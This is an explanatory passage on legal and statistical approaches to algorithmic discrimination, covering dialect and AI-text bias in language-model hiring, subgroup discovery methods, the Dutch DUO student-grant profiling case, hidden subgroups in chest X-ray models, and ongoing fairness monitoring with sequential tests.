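All prediction sorts people into groups. An insurer that sets premiums only by mileage still charges some careful drivers for the accidents of others who drive as far. If judging people by group averages were always discriminatory, nobody could use statistics to make decisions about them. Wachter's principle also seems too broad, because many legitimate criteria are outside a person's control. She allows exceptions, such as genuine job requirements, but the principle's breadth then depends largely on how generous those exceptions are.

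The legal scholar Tal Zarsky questions how harmful such discrimination is. People may not feel demeaned by a grouping they have never heard of, a slightly higher price may be trivial, and a single encounter with a bank may involve little imbalance of power. He accepts that this changes if one company dominates the market and people have no alternative. The same could happen if many lenders bought the same scoring system, because an applicant refused by one would probably be refused by the others. A rule limited to essential goods, and to cases where people can't easily go elsewhere, would answer much of this objection without affecting most advertising and shop prices.

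Open lists also create uncertainty, because companies can't know in advance which criteria a court will reject. Courts could spend their time on trivial complaints, such as small differences in tax between types of car, and judges who add new grounds lack the democratic authority of legislators. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that the named grounds in a hybrid list give everyone a benchmark, and that courts can demand stronger reasons the closer a new ground is to a named one. Precedents would make the law more predictable over time, but a company can retrain its system in a week, much faster than precedents accumulate. Article 14 has had open wording since 1950, but it binds states, and private companies have a stronger claim than states to know the rules beforehand.

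Other kinds of law may fit better than discrimination law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it protects individuals whatever group they belong to. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that these rules had hardly been applied in practice, but that has begun to change. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, and in 2025 it strengthened people's right to an explanation. However, the right to an explanation doesn't make it unlawful to use an irrelevant criterion. Wachter suggests combining her theory with a "right to reasonable inferences", an idea from her earlier work on data protection.

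*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) proposes rules for each sector. This makes sense because whether a criterion is relevant depends on the decision. A flat number might be relevant to the risk of burglary, but it is hard to see how it is relevant to someone's driving. A sector rule can also specify exactly which criteria companies must avoid. Its weakness is that a regulator can prohibit a criterion only after discovering that companies use it.

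### Candidate new grounds in language models

Employers now use language models to screen applications, and several experiments suggest that these models respond to things that have little to do with merit. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair had the same message in African American English and in standard American English. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

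The models favoured standard English even when they rated one tweet at a time. The effect size for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The bias generally grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by an average of 52 percent, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from eight to eleven. Hiring systems often have to rank candidates against each other, so a test that presents applicants one at a time could underestimate the bias. But rating tweets isn't the same as choosing employees, and some other versions of Llama, one of the three models, showed smaller effects in the side-by-side test.

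The bias is also hard to remove. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but still judged speakers negatively by their dialect. Asking a model about race directly can therefore make it seem less biased than it is.

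In the United States, a victim could treat this dialect as a proxy for race. Speakers of German dialects have a harder case. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about them. More than 40 percent of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, and most of them do not belong to an ethnic minority. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart ruled that even East Germans are not an ethnic group under anti-discrimination law. A Bavarian applicant could instead invoke Article 14, which names language, but would first have to persuade a court that language includes dialect.

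Prestige is another possible new ground. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers disadvantaged authors from lower-ranked institutions and gave senior authors higher ratings. In a few cases the models overcompensated and favoured the lower-ranked institution. None of the directives lists a person's university as a protected ground.

A preference for AI-written text has no such long history. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the facts in the rest of it, and each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's. After adjusting for writing quality, the study found a bias of 67 to 82 percent in the major models. The bias is the chance of choosing the model's own summary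 minus the chance of choosing the applicant's, so at 82 percent the model chose its own about 91 times in 100.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. It might be smaller in practice, because the models were given only the résumé summaries, not the work experience or education, and half of the original summaries were 50 words or shorter.

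It is less clear whether models prefer their own writing or AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) investigated the question with data from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Each model judged texts by all five, so Żatuchin could separate a preference for a model's own text from a preference for AI text in general.

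The general preference was large. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. The additional preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. On this evidence, an applicant gains much more from using any good model than from matching the employer's. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

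*AI-AI Bias* describes the preference as possible discrimination against "humans in general". In hiring, however, the applicants who benefit are also human. The disadvantaged group is people who write their own applications, and no European directive protects them. Older applicants might have a claim of indirect age discrimination if they used AI tools less, but they would need evidence of that difference. Under Wachter's theory, whether this is a new ground of discrimination depends on whether applicants know about the preference. Those who do can use a chatbot, much as they could switch browsers, unless the employer forbids it. The employer has better options, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or combining its vote with those of smaller models, which reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent in the résumé experiment.

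## How can a harmed group be found if nobody listed it in advance?

Researchers found the bias against dialect speakers because they suspected it and designed an experiment to test for it. Few people would think to test whether an insurer charges more for flats with a letter in the number. An alternative, called subgroup discovery, is to search a system's results for groups with unusually bad outcomes, without naming the groups beforehand. This can find groups that no list includes, but it also turns up many that only look badly treated, because with enough comparisons some large gaps will appear by chance.

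### How many groups there are

Suppose a lender records ten yes/no facts about each applicant, such as whether they rent, have children or moved house in the past year. Each fact alone defines two groups, which makes 20. Each of the 45 pairs of facts defines four groups (renters with children, renters without, and so on), which adds 180. Each of the 120 combinations of three facts defines eight groups, which adds 960 and brings the total to 1,160.

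The lender compares each group's refusal rate with everyone else's and flags the group if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Even if the system treats everyone alike, the lender should expect about 58 false alarms (5 percent of 1,160 groups). If one group really is being harmed, it will be among about 59 flagged groups.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. The lender then raises an alarm only if a gap would occur by chance less than about once in 23,000 times, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm at 5 percent or below. But for a group of a given size, the gap must now be about twice as large to raise an alarm, so the lender will miss more real harm. It is most likely to miss harm to small groups, and combining characteristics quickly makes groups small. If each of three unrelated characteristics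 applies to one applicant in ten, only one in 1,000 has all three.

The lender can also check its alarms on fresh data, for example by searching half of its records and testing only the flagged groups on the other half. If all 58 alarms are false, about three will still be significant in a second test at the 5 percent level, and a Bonferroni correction for 58 tests would usually remove those too. The second half also gives a less inflated estimate of each gap, because a search tends to pick out groups whose gaps look larger by chance. Splitting the records halves the number of people available for each step, but a lender that keeps monitoring its system can avoid this by using the next few months' applications for the second test.

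### Searching combinations of recorded characteristics

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example of what a short list of groups can miss. Here it is with 100 applicants in each combination of race and sex:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 approved | 0 approved | 50% |
| Women | 0 approved | 100 approved | 50% |
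| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A hypothetical system could look perfectly fair by race and by sex, yet refuse every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common techniques for making systems fairer often equalise results for each characteristic separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics.

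Kearns and colleagues score each group g by multiplying its size by its gap:

score(g) = α(g) × β(g)

Here α is the group's share of the population, and β is the difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. A system passes if no group scores above a chosen limit, γ.

In the jobseeker example from the previous section, older migrant women made up 2 percent of jobseekers, and the agency offered them training about 25 percentage points less often than average. Their score is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. A group containing half of all jobseekers would get the same score if it were offered training one percentage point less often than average. Multiplying by group size prevents alarms about tiny groups whose rates vary by chance, but it also means that a severe harm to a few people may count no more than a slight harm to many. An auditor who wants to protect small minorities needs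 a very low limit on the score, and enough data to make that limit meaningful.

A computer can easily check 1,160 groups one at a time. But Kearns and colleagues used data with 18 protected attributes, and 18 yes/no attributes in any combination would define about 387 million groups. To avoid checking each one, they turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from people's protected characteristics alone. If the system approves half of all applicants and the second model is right clearly more than half the time, some group must have an unusual approval rate. The auditor then calculates the score of the group the second model predicts will be approved and of the group it predicts will be refused. To look for unequal errors instead of unequal approvals, the auditor does the same using only people with the same true outcome,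 such as those who repaid.

This search is only as reliable as the second model. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is as hard as a learning problem that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve in every case. Ordinary training methods often do well on real data, but if the second model finds nothing, the auditor can't be sure whether the system is fair or the search failed.

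A search for harmed groups can't cover every conceivable group, because any imperfect system performs very badly for the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The auditor therefore has to stick to groups with fairly simple descriptions, and needs more data as the descriptions get more complicated.

The same approach can repair a system. One algorithm searches for the worst-treated group, another adjusts the system to reduce that group's gap, and the two alternate. Kearns and colleagues tested this on American data about crime in local communities. They roughly equalised false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of the 18 attributes could define, and the system's predictions remained useful.

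Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed at about the same time, applies a similar idea to scores. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted 80 percent chance of repaying, about 80 percent repay. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection. Suppose 1,000 applicants get a score of 80 percent and 800 of them repay. The score is calibrated overall, but if 100 of the applicants live in a new district and only 60 of those repay, it is too high for the district and slightly too low for everyone else. The training procedure searches for such mismatches, corrects the scores of the people affected, and repeats until it finds none. As with COMPAS, though, calibrated scores can still produce unequal error rates.

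These methods suit problems like that of the older migrant women, where the data include all the relevant characteristics but nobody has thought to combine them. The mathematics isn't limited to legally protected characteristics, so an auditor could add others, such as postcode or browser. But the methods can't find a group that differs from others only in something missing from the data.

### The Dutch student grants

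In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, worth some €200 more a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays the grants, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whom to investigate. The profile was a simple formula, not machine learning:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

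The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lowest levels of vocational education. Students generally got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents, and the adjustment depended partly on how long they had lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Before any adjustment, a 19-year-old living seven kilometres from their parents would score 78 in the lowest vocational levels but 52 at university. The Dutch data protection authority later found no objective justification for the risk factors, according to DataGuidance.

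DUO didn't record where students or their parents came from, so it could not detect a disparity by origin from its own data. Journalists exposed the disparity in June 2023 by reporting that more than 95 percent of the students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on origin, then supplied totals by origin group, covering more than 300,000 students.

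*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, used these totals to compare students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Stage of the process | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile flags the student as high risk | 2.0 times |
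| Staff select the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| A home visit finds no misuse | 3.0 times |

The staff made the disparity much larger. Among students whom the profile had flagged, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students, the ratio was 1.8. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. But their instructions excluded student houses from visits and said that being registered at a relative's address could be a reason for a visit, although the law allows students registered there to claim the larger grant.

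Checking one group more often also uncovers more misuse in that group. If DUO had trained a machine-learning system on its own case files, the system would have learned that these students were riskier, an example of label bias. Nobody knows whether they misused grants more often, because DUO did too few random checks to tell.

The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*.

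### What clustering added

Could anyone have spotted the problem without data on origin? Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a tool that groups people by their characteristics and looks for clusters with unusual results. They adapted an algorithm that other researchers had developed for recommendation systems. It works like this:

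1. Choose a number that describes how the system treated each person, such as whether it made an error about them.
2. Set aside a fifth of the people for testing, and put everyone else in one cluster.
3. Take the cluster in which the number varies most, and split it in two so that each half contains people with similar characteristics.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough. Repeat the third step until no more splits are possible.
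5. Assign the people set aside to the nearest clusters, and test whether each cluster's average differs from everyone else's, with a Bonferroni correction.

Holstege and colleagues added the last step. In simulations where every cluster had the same true average, measuring the gaps on the data used for clustering made some clusters look much worse off than others. Using fresh data removed these gaps, but without the Bonferroni correction, the tool still raised false alarms well over 5 percent of the time.

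For the student grants, Holstege and colleagues used the high-risk flag rather than errors, because DUO had checked the facts for only 3,179 students. They ran the tool on 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those whose distance from their parents was unknown, and got three clusters. They estimated the last column below afterwards from the Statistics Netherlands totals, which the tool did not use.

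| Typical members | Students | Flagged as high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most flags also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. The tool gave a similar result for 2019.

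This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the tool used the same three characteristics as the risk profile and so largely reproduced its formula. Anyone who had read DUO's scoring table could have seen that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. The tool only identified which students to ask about. The answer came from Statistics Netherlands, and Holstege and colleagues already knew it when they ran the test. The tool could be more valuable for a system with hundreds of inputs and no readable formula, but this case doesn't show how well it would work there.

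The tool can also miss harmed groups. It splits clusters by people's characteristics and uses their results only to decide which cluster to split next, so if the people a system treats badly have little in common in the recorded data, they will be scattered across several clusters. Small groups can be missed too, because the smallest cluster size that Holstege and colleagues considered for 2014 was 5,000 students. They examined only the profile's flags, so they could not have detected the larger disparity that the staff introduced.

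### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

An X-ray doesn't come with a list of yes/no facts to combine. Hospitals may record a patient's age and sex, but not the position of a tube or the type of machine. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried to find groups in the images themselves. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records, and then applied a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

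1. Run each X-ray through a separate, general-purpose image model, which turns its appearance into a list of numbers.
2. Add the diagnostic model's prediction for that X-ray.
3. Fit a statistical model that sorts the X-rays into 15 groups, so that those in a group look alike and get similar predictions.
4. Sort a fresh set of X-rays into the same groups, and use the recorded diagnoses to measure the errors in each group.
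5. Search the records for characteristics that are unusually common or rare in each group.

The table compares the results with those for groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, age and camera angle. Sensitivity (the true positive rate) is here the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected.

| | Groups from recorded attributes | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
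| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |

Differing disease rates could explain most of the spread in accuracy between groups. Overall, the model recognised only 47 percent of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared 94 percent of the other patients, so it is less accurate in groups where enlarged hearts are common. If both percentages were the same in every group, accuracy would be about 90 percent in a group where 8 percent of patients had the condition, and about 65 percent in a group where 61 percent had it.

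Sensitivity is different because it counts only patients who have the condition. Bissoto and colleagues rightly conclude that disease rates alone can't account for the disparities. But the 10 to 98 percent range in sensitivity is also partly due to the method, which uses the model's predictions to form the groups. A group of X-rays that the model almost always calls positive will contain hardly any missed cases. In the group with 98 percent sensitivity, for example, the model correctly cleared only 2 percent of healthy patients.

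Predictions were a defining feature of four of the 15 groups. Among the other eleven, sensitivity ranged from 10 to 50 percent, still about twice the range for recorded attributes. Disease rates may also contribute indirectly, because a model that has learned that enlarged hearts are rare in a certain kind of image tends to score such images lower, and a fixed cut-off then misses more real cases.

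Bissoto and colleagues also measured how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, whatever the cut-off, using the 0.5-to-1 scale described earlier. On this scale, only the group with 98 percent sensitivity differed significantly from the rest. The model may therefore rank patients in many groups about as well as it does elsewhere, but use a cut-off that doesn't suit those groups. Some groups may also have been too small to reveal a difference.

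Patients in these groups could still suffer serious harm. In a group with many heavy men, the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts (±10 percentage points). Comparing men with women would not have revealed this, because the model found 48 percent of enlarged hearts in men and 46 percent in women.

### How the groups were checked

Bissoto and colleagues first tested the method on X-rays to which they had added hidden groups themselves, because nobody knows the true hidden groups in a real collection. They marked each image with a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, both or neither, and made each mark four times as common for sick patients as for healthy ones. The method separated all four combinations without any information about the marks. An auditor who knew about only one of the marks would have missed most of the resulting gap in accuracy. However, the marks were designed to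 influence the model strongly, so subtler groups would be harder to find.

In the real X-rays, camera angle and medical devices such as tubes were strongly linked to many groups, while sex and ethnicity had little to do with most of them. Some groups had no clear explanation. Two groups had similar profiles, both with many medical devices, yet the model recognised 39 percent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other.

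One group on which the model did poorly contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on sick and healthy patients. The improvement suggests that the group reflected a real weakness in the model, but the evidence is weak because only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers.

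The groups found also depended on the image model used in the search. Replacing the general-purpose model with one trained on biomedical images produced gaps about as large, but in different groups. Four of the new groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. Another consisted mainly of older patients, among whom the model being tested recognised only 17 percent of enlarged hearts. A hospital that ran only one version of the search would have missed some of the affected patients.

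### Looking for hidden bias before training

All of these searches need a finished system. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have developed a tool called G-AUDIT that examines the dataset instead. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's journal publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images.

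The tool looks for shortcuts. If one clinic supplied most of the cancer images in a dataset, a model might learn to recognise that clinic's camera instead of cancer. It would then make more mistakes on patients from other clinics, a group that few fairness checklists include.

An attribute is likely to be a shortcut only if it carries information about the diagnosis and a model can detect it in the image. Drenkow and colleagues measure the first property, "utility", as H(Y) − H(Y | A), the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known, with a correction for chance. They measure the second, "detectability", by training a model to predict the attribute and testing it on images it hasn't seen. Where the disease itself changes the image, they do this separately for sick and healthy patients, because otherwise a model could predict a patient's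 age, for example, by recognising a disease of old age.

They applied the tool to a collection of 25,331 skin images. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size scored highest on both measures, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The original size remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images.

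To estimate how much such a shortcut could hurt the model's performance, they added an artificial mark to the images, with about the same utility as these attributes, and reversed its link to cancer in the test data. The model's score fell by about 0.2 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, so this drop is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

In another test, Drenkow and colleagues examined notes in which doctors used potentially stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But specialty was linked to demographics in that hospital system, where all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were Black. An attribute that looks technical can therefore stand in for a demographic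 group.

G-AUDIT doesn't measure whether a group has enough data. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour barely helps to predict whether a lesion in this dataset is malignant. A model could still do badly on dark skin because it was trained on too few examples of it. The tool also considers only recorded attributes, although these can include technical details that fairness audits normally ignore. A high score isn't always a problem, because an attribute such as age may be a legitimate clue to disease. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts in the field have to make that judgement.

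### Deciding whether a group was wronged

A discovered cluster is a statistical pattern that can support different accounts of who was wronged. In the student-grant case, the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues estimate that these students made up 41 percent of the most heavily flagged cluster. The other 20,000 or so had a Dutch or European background, and the profile had flagged many of them for the same reasons. Amnesty International argues in *Profiled without protection* (2024) that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. If so, many vocational students of Dutch origin were wronged too. The clustering can't settle whether they were, and their legal position depends on which grounds of discrimination the law recognises.

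A large gap might also be justified. If vocational students living near their parents had misused grants far more often than others, DUO would have had a stronger case for checking them more. Someone has to find out whether that was true, whether the checks were proportionate, and how they affected students who had done nothing wrong. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* describes guidance, based on a report by Weerts, that advises organisations to have a multidisciplinary team analyse their systems. Weerts thinks profiling can be acceptable in some cases if organisations do it very well, but doubts it is always worth the cost of the experts needed. A Dutch state commission has gone further and recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

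Hospitals can sometimes act before anyone can explain what the patients in a badly served group have in common. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending these patients' X-rays to a specialist, which could prevent missed diagnoses while clinicians look for the cause. A government that owes people compensation, however, must define the group first so it can decide whom to pay.

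## How are disparities tracked once a system is in use?

A search for harmed groups shows how a system performed when the data were collected. Lenders, hospitals and governments may keep using the system for years, and a gap between groups can open, close or reverse in that time. To track the gap, they have to repeat the measurement and decide in advance how large a change calls for action.

### Why a system that passed its tests can become unfair

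A group's error rate can change after deployment because of distribution shift, in which the people a system judges no longer resemble the people in its training data. Suppose a lender's rule wrongly refuses 10 percent of good borrowers with a long credit history and 30 percent of those who recently moved to the country. If recent arrivals make up a tenth of the good borrowers in one group, the group's false negative rate is 12 percent. If their share grows to half, the rate rises to 20 percent, even though the rule hasn't changed.

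*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the inputs "data drift" and distinguishes it from "concept drift", where the same features start to indicate a different outcome. For example, if a factory that employs many members of B is about to close, a steady wage there no longer predicts repayment as well as it did.

Developers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data, but this can also create gaps between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predict death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital after surgery, using 1.74 million cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps shifted over time in both the original models and the versions they kept updating. When the gaps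 had been stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When they had been shifting, updates restored fairness in some cases and widened the gaps in others. The updates targeted performance for the whole population, which improved more than the gaps did.

People also adapt to a system. If a college announces a cut-off for its entrance exam, applicants who can afford private lessons will pay for them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to define "social burden", the average amount that qualified students have to spend to get in. A college could admit equal shares of two groups and still impose a much larger burden on one of them.

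Finally, a system's outputs can shape its later inputs, as when badly served users leave an app and take their data with them.

### The monitoring loop

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide monitoring into six stages. A lender could carry them out like this:

1. **Define.** Choose a measure, such as the gap in false negative rates between A and B, a baseline to compare it with, and the largest gap to tolerate. Name the person who will receive alarms and can suspend the system.
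2. **Observe.** Record every application, score and decision, the version of the model that produced it, and later whether the borrower repaid.
3. **Detect.** Compare the new results with the baseline for each group and for combinations of groups, and occasionally run a subgroup search for groups that nobody listed.
4. **Notify.** Send an alarm to the person named in the first stage.
5. **Analyse.** Look for simple causes first, such as a broken data feed or a redesigned form. Then check whether the applicants have changed, and whether the gap began with a particular version of the model.
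6. **Respond.** Repair the data, return to an earlier version, retrain the model or suspend it, and reconsider the applications it wrongly refused. Then keep measuring, because the correction may have created a gap somewhere else.

If the lender compares each month only with the month before, a gap that grows by half a point a month never looks alarming, even though it grows by 12 points in two years. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline, such as the last test before launch, would reveal the growth. The lender can also compare the system's results with those of the loan officers it replaced to see whether the system is an improvement.

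According to Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review, software already does much of the observing, detecting and notifying, but the other three stages still depend heavily on people. An alert therefore does little good unless someone has the time and authority to investigate it.

### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

Suppose the lender tests each week's decisions for a gap at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the system is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93 percent. The lender could make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the permitted risk of a false alarm. But by the tenth test, it would flag a gap only if chance would produce one that large less than about once in 20,000 times.

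Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a better solution. Imagine a sceptic who starts with one euro and bets that the system is unfair. In each round she stakes money on the decisions for one applicant from A and one from B, before she sees them:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and λ is the size of her bet. If λ is 0.5, her wealth grows by half when the lender approves only the applicant from A, halves when it approves only the one from B, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same approval rate, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so on average she gains nothing. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever reaches 20 euros is then at most 5 percent. The lender can therefore check her wealth after every round, for as long as it likes,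 and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 euros.

If the lender approves 75 percent of A and 50 percent of B, then in a typical run of eight rounds the sceptic wins three, loses one and draws four. This multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.7, so she reaches 20 euros after about 46 rounds. In practice nobody knows the size or direction of the gap beforehand, so the method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each round, which takes somewhat longer. Halving the gap makes the expected wait roughly four times as long.

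Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. At any given rate of false alarms, the betting test almost always detected a real gap fastest. Conventional tests that were not corrected for repetition were occasionally faster, but only when they raised false alarms about half the time or more. The betting test also works if the system starts out fair and becomes unfair later, although it can miss a gap that opens and soon closes. A lender willing to tolerate a small gap can build that tolerance into the bets.

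### Estimating the gap as decisions come in

The betting test shows that there is a gap but not how large it is. Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that give a range for the gap after every decision, such as 3 to 9 percentage points, and narrow that range as data accumulate. Each update took less than a millisecond in their experiments.

They offer two kinds of guarantee. With a "pointwise" guarantee of 95 percent, the range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true gap at any moment chosen in advance, but someone who watches for long enough will almost certainly see a wrong range. With a "uniform" guarantee, there is a 95 percent chance that every range, now and in future, contains the true gap. Those ranges are wider, but a lender that could raise an alarm on any day needs them for the same reason it needs the betting test.

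The monitors rely on the probabilities behind the decisions staying fixed, but distribution shift changes them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore distinguish a system's average fairness so far from its fairness now. If a lender has no gap for 100 weeks and then a gap of 20 points for ten weeks, the average since launch is less than two points. Measuring only the last ten weeks would show the full gap, but it would cover far fewer people, so chance would affect the result more. They also show that no monitor can guarantee long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system can change, because a system that has been fair for its first million decisions could be unfair in all the rest.

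"Enforcers" override decisions to keep a measure of disparity within a target range. Using them in lending would be legally risky, since reversing a refusal because of the applicant's ethnic group looks like direct discrimination.

Software for this kind of monitoring is still new. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) say in *FairMon* that the available tools were not made for checking fairness and have serious shortcomings when used for it. Their own tool lets an auditor write a measure such as "the probability of approval, given that the applicant belongs to B" directly into the monitor. An outside auditor without access to the lender's records can instead send test cases to the system one at a time and stop once the answer is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for this situation. These tests measure how the system treats the auditor's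 cases, so the results may not match what happens to real applicants.

### Small groups can take years

Suppose a hospital network uses software to detect a disease in scans. The network knows from thousands of cases that the software misses 10 percent of sick patients overall, and it wants to find out if the rate in a small ethnic group is 15 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a test at the 5 percent level, the number of sick patients it needs from the group is about

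n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² ≈ 400

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, and 0.05 is the difference between the two rates. (Another common approximation gives about 320.)

Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans a week and 2 percent of them, or 20, come from this group. If a fifth of those patients have the disease, the network gets four useful cases a week and needs about 100 weeks to collect enough. By then the software will have missed about 60 sick patients in the group, instead of 40 at the normal rate.

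A test after ten weeks would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the problem, so a report of "no significant gap" would be weak evidence that no gap exists. Ferrara calls this a "no-power zone". Sequential tests don't remove this limit, but they let the network stop early if the gap is large. For example, a miss rate of 30 percent would take only about 40 sick patients, or ten weeks, to detect.

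The network could also pool its results with nine others of the same size that use the same version of the software, and together they could finish in ten weeks. Or it could monitor how often the software flags patients from the group, since all 20 scans a week count toward that rate. But the rate also changes when the disease becomes more or less common, so a change is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unequal errors.

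### When outcomes arrive late or never

All this assumes that someone eventually learns whether the system was right. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. It could use missed payments in the first six months instead, but these may predict default better in some groups than in others. Seasonal workers, for example, may miss payments in winter and catch up in summer.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can estimate how many would have by approving a few of them at random. In the loan example near the beginning, 36 of the 100 people refused from group B would have repaid. If the lender approved ten of the 100, it would expect three or four to repay, which suggests that roughly a third of the refusals were mistakes. Ten people are far too few for a precise estimate, so the lender would have to approve more and accept losing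 money on about six in every ten. The betting test can use data collected this way if the lender knows each person's probability of entering the sample, because the test gives more weight to people who were less likely to enter it.

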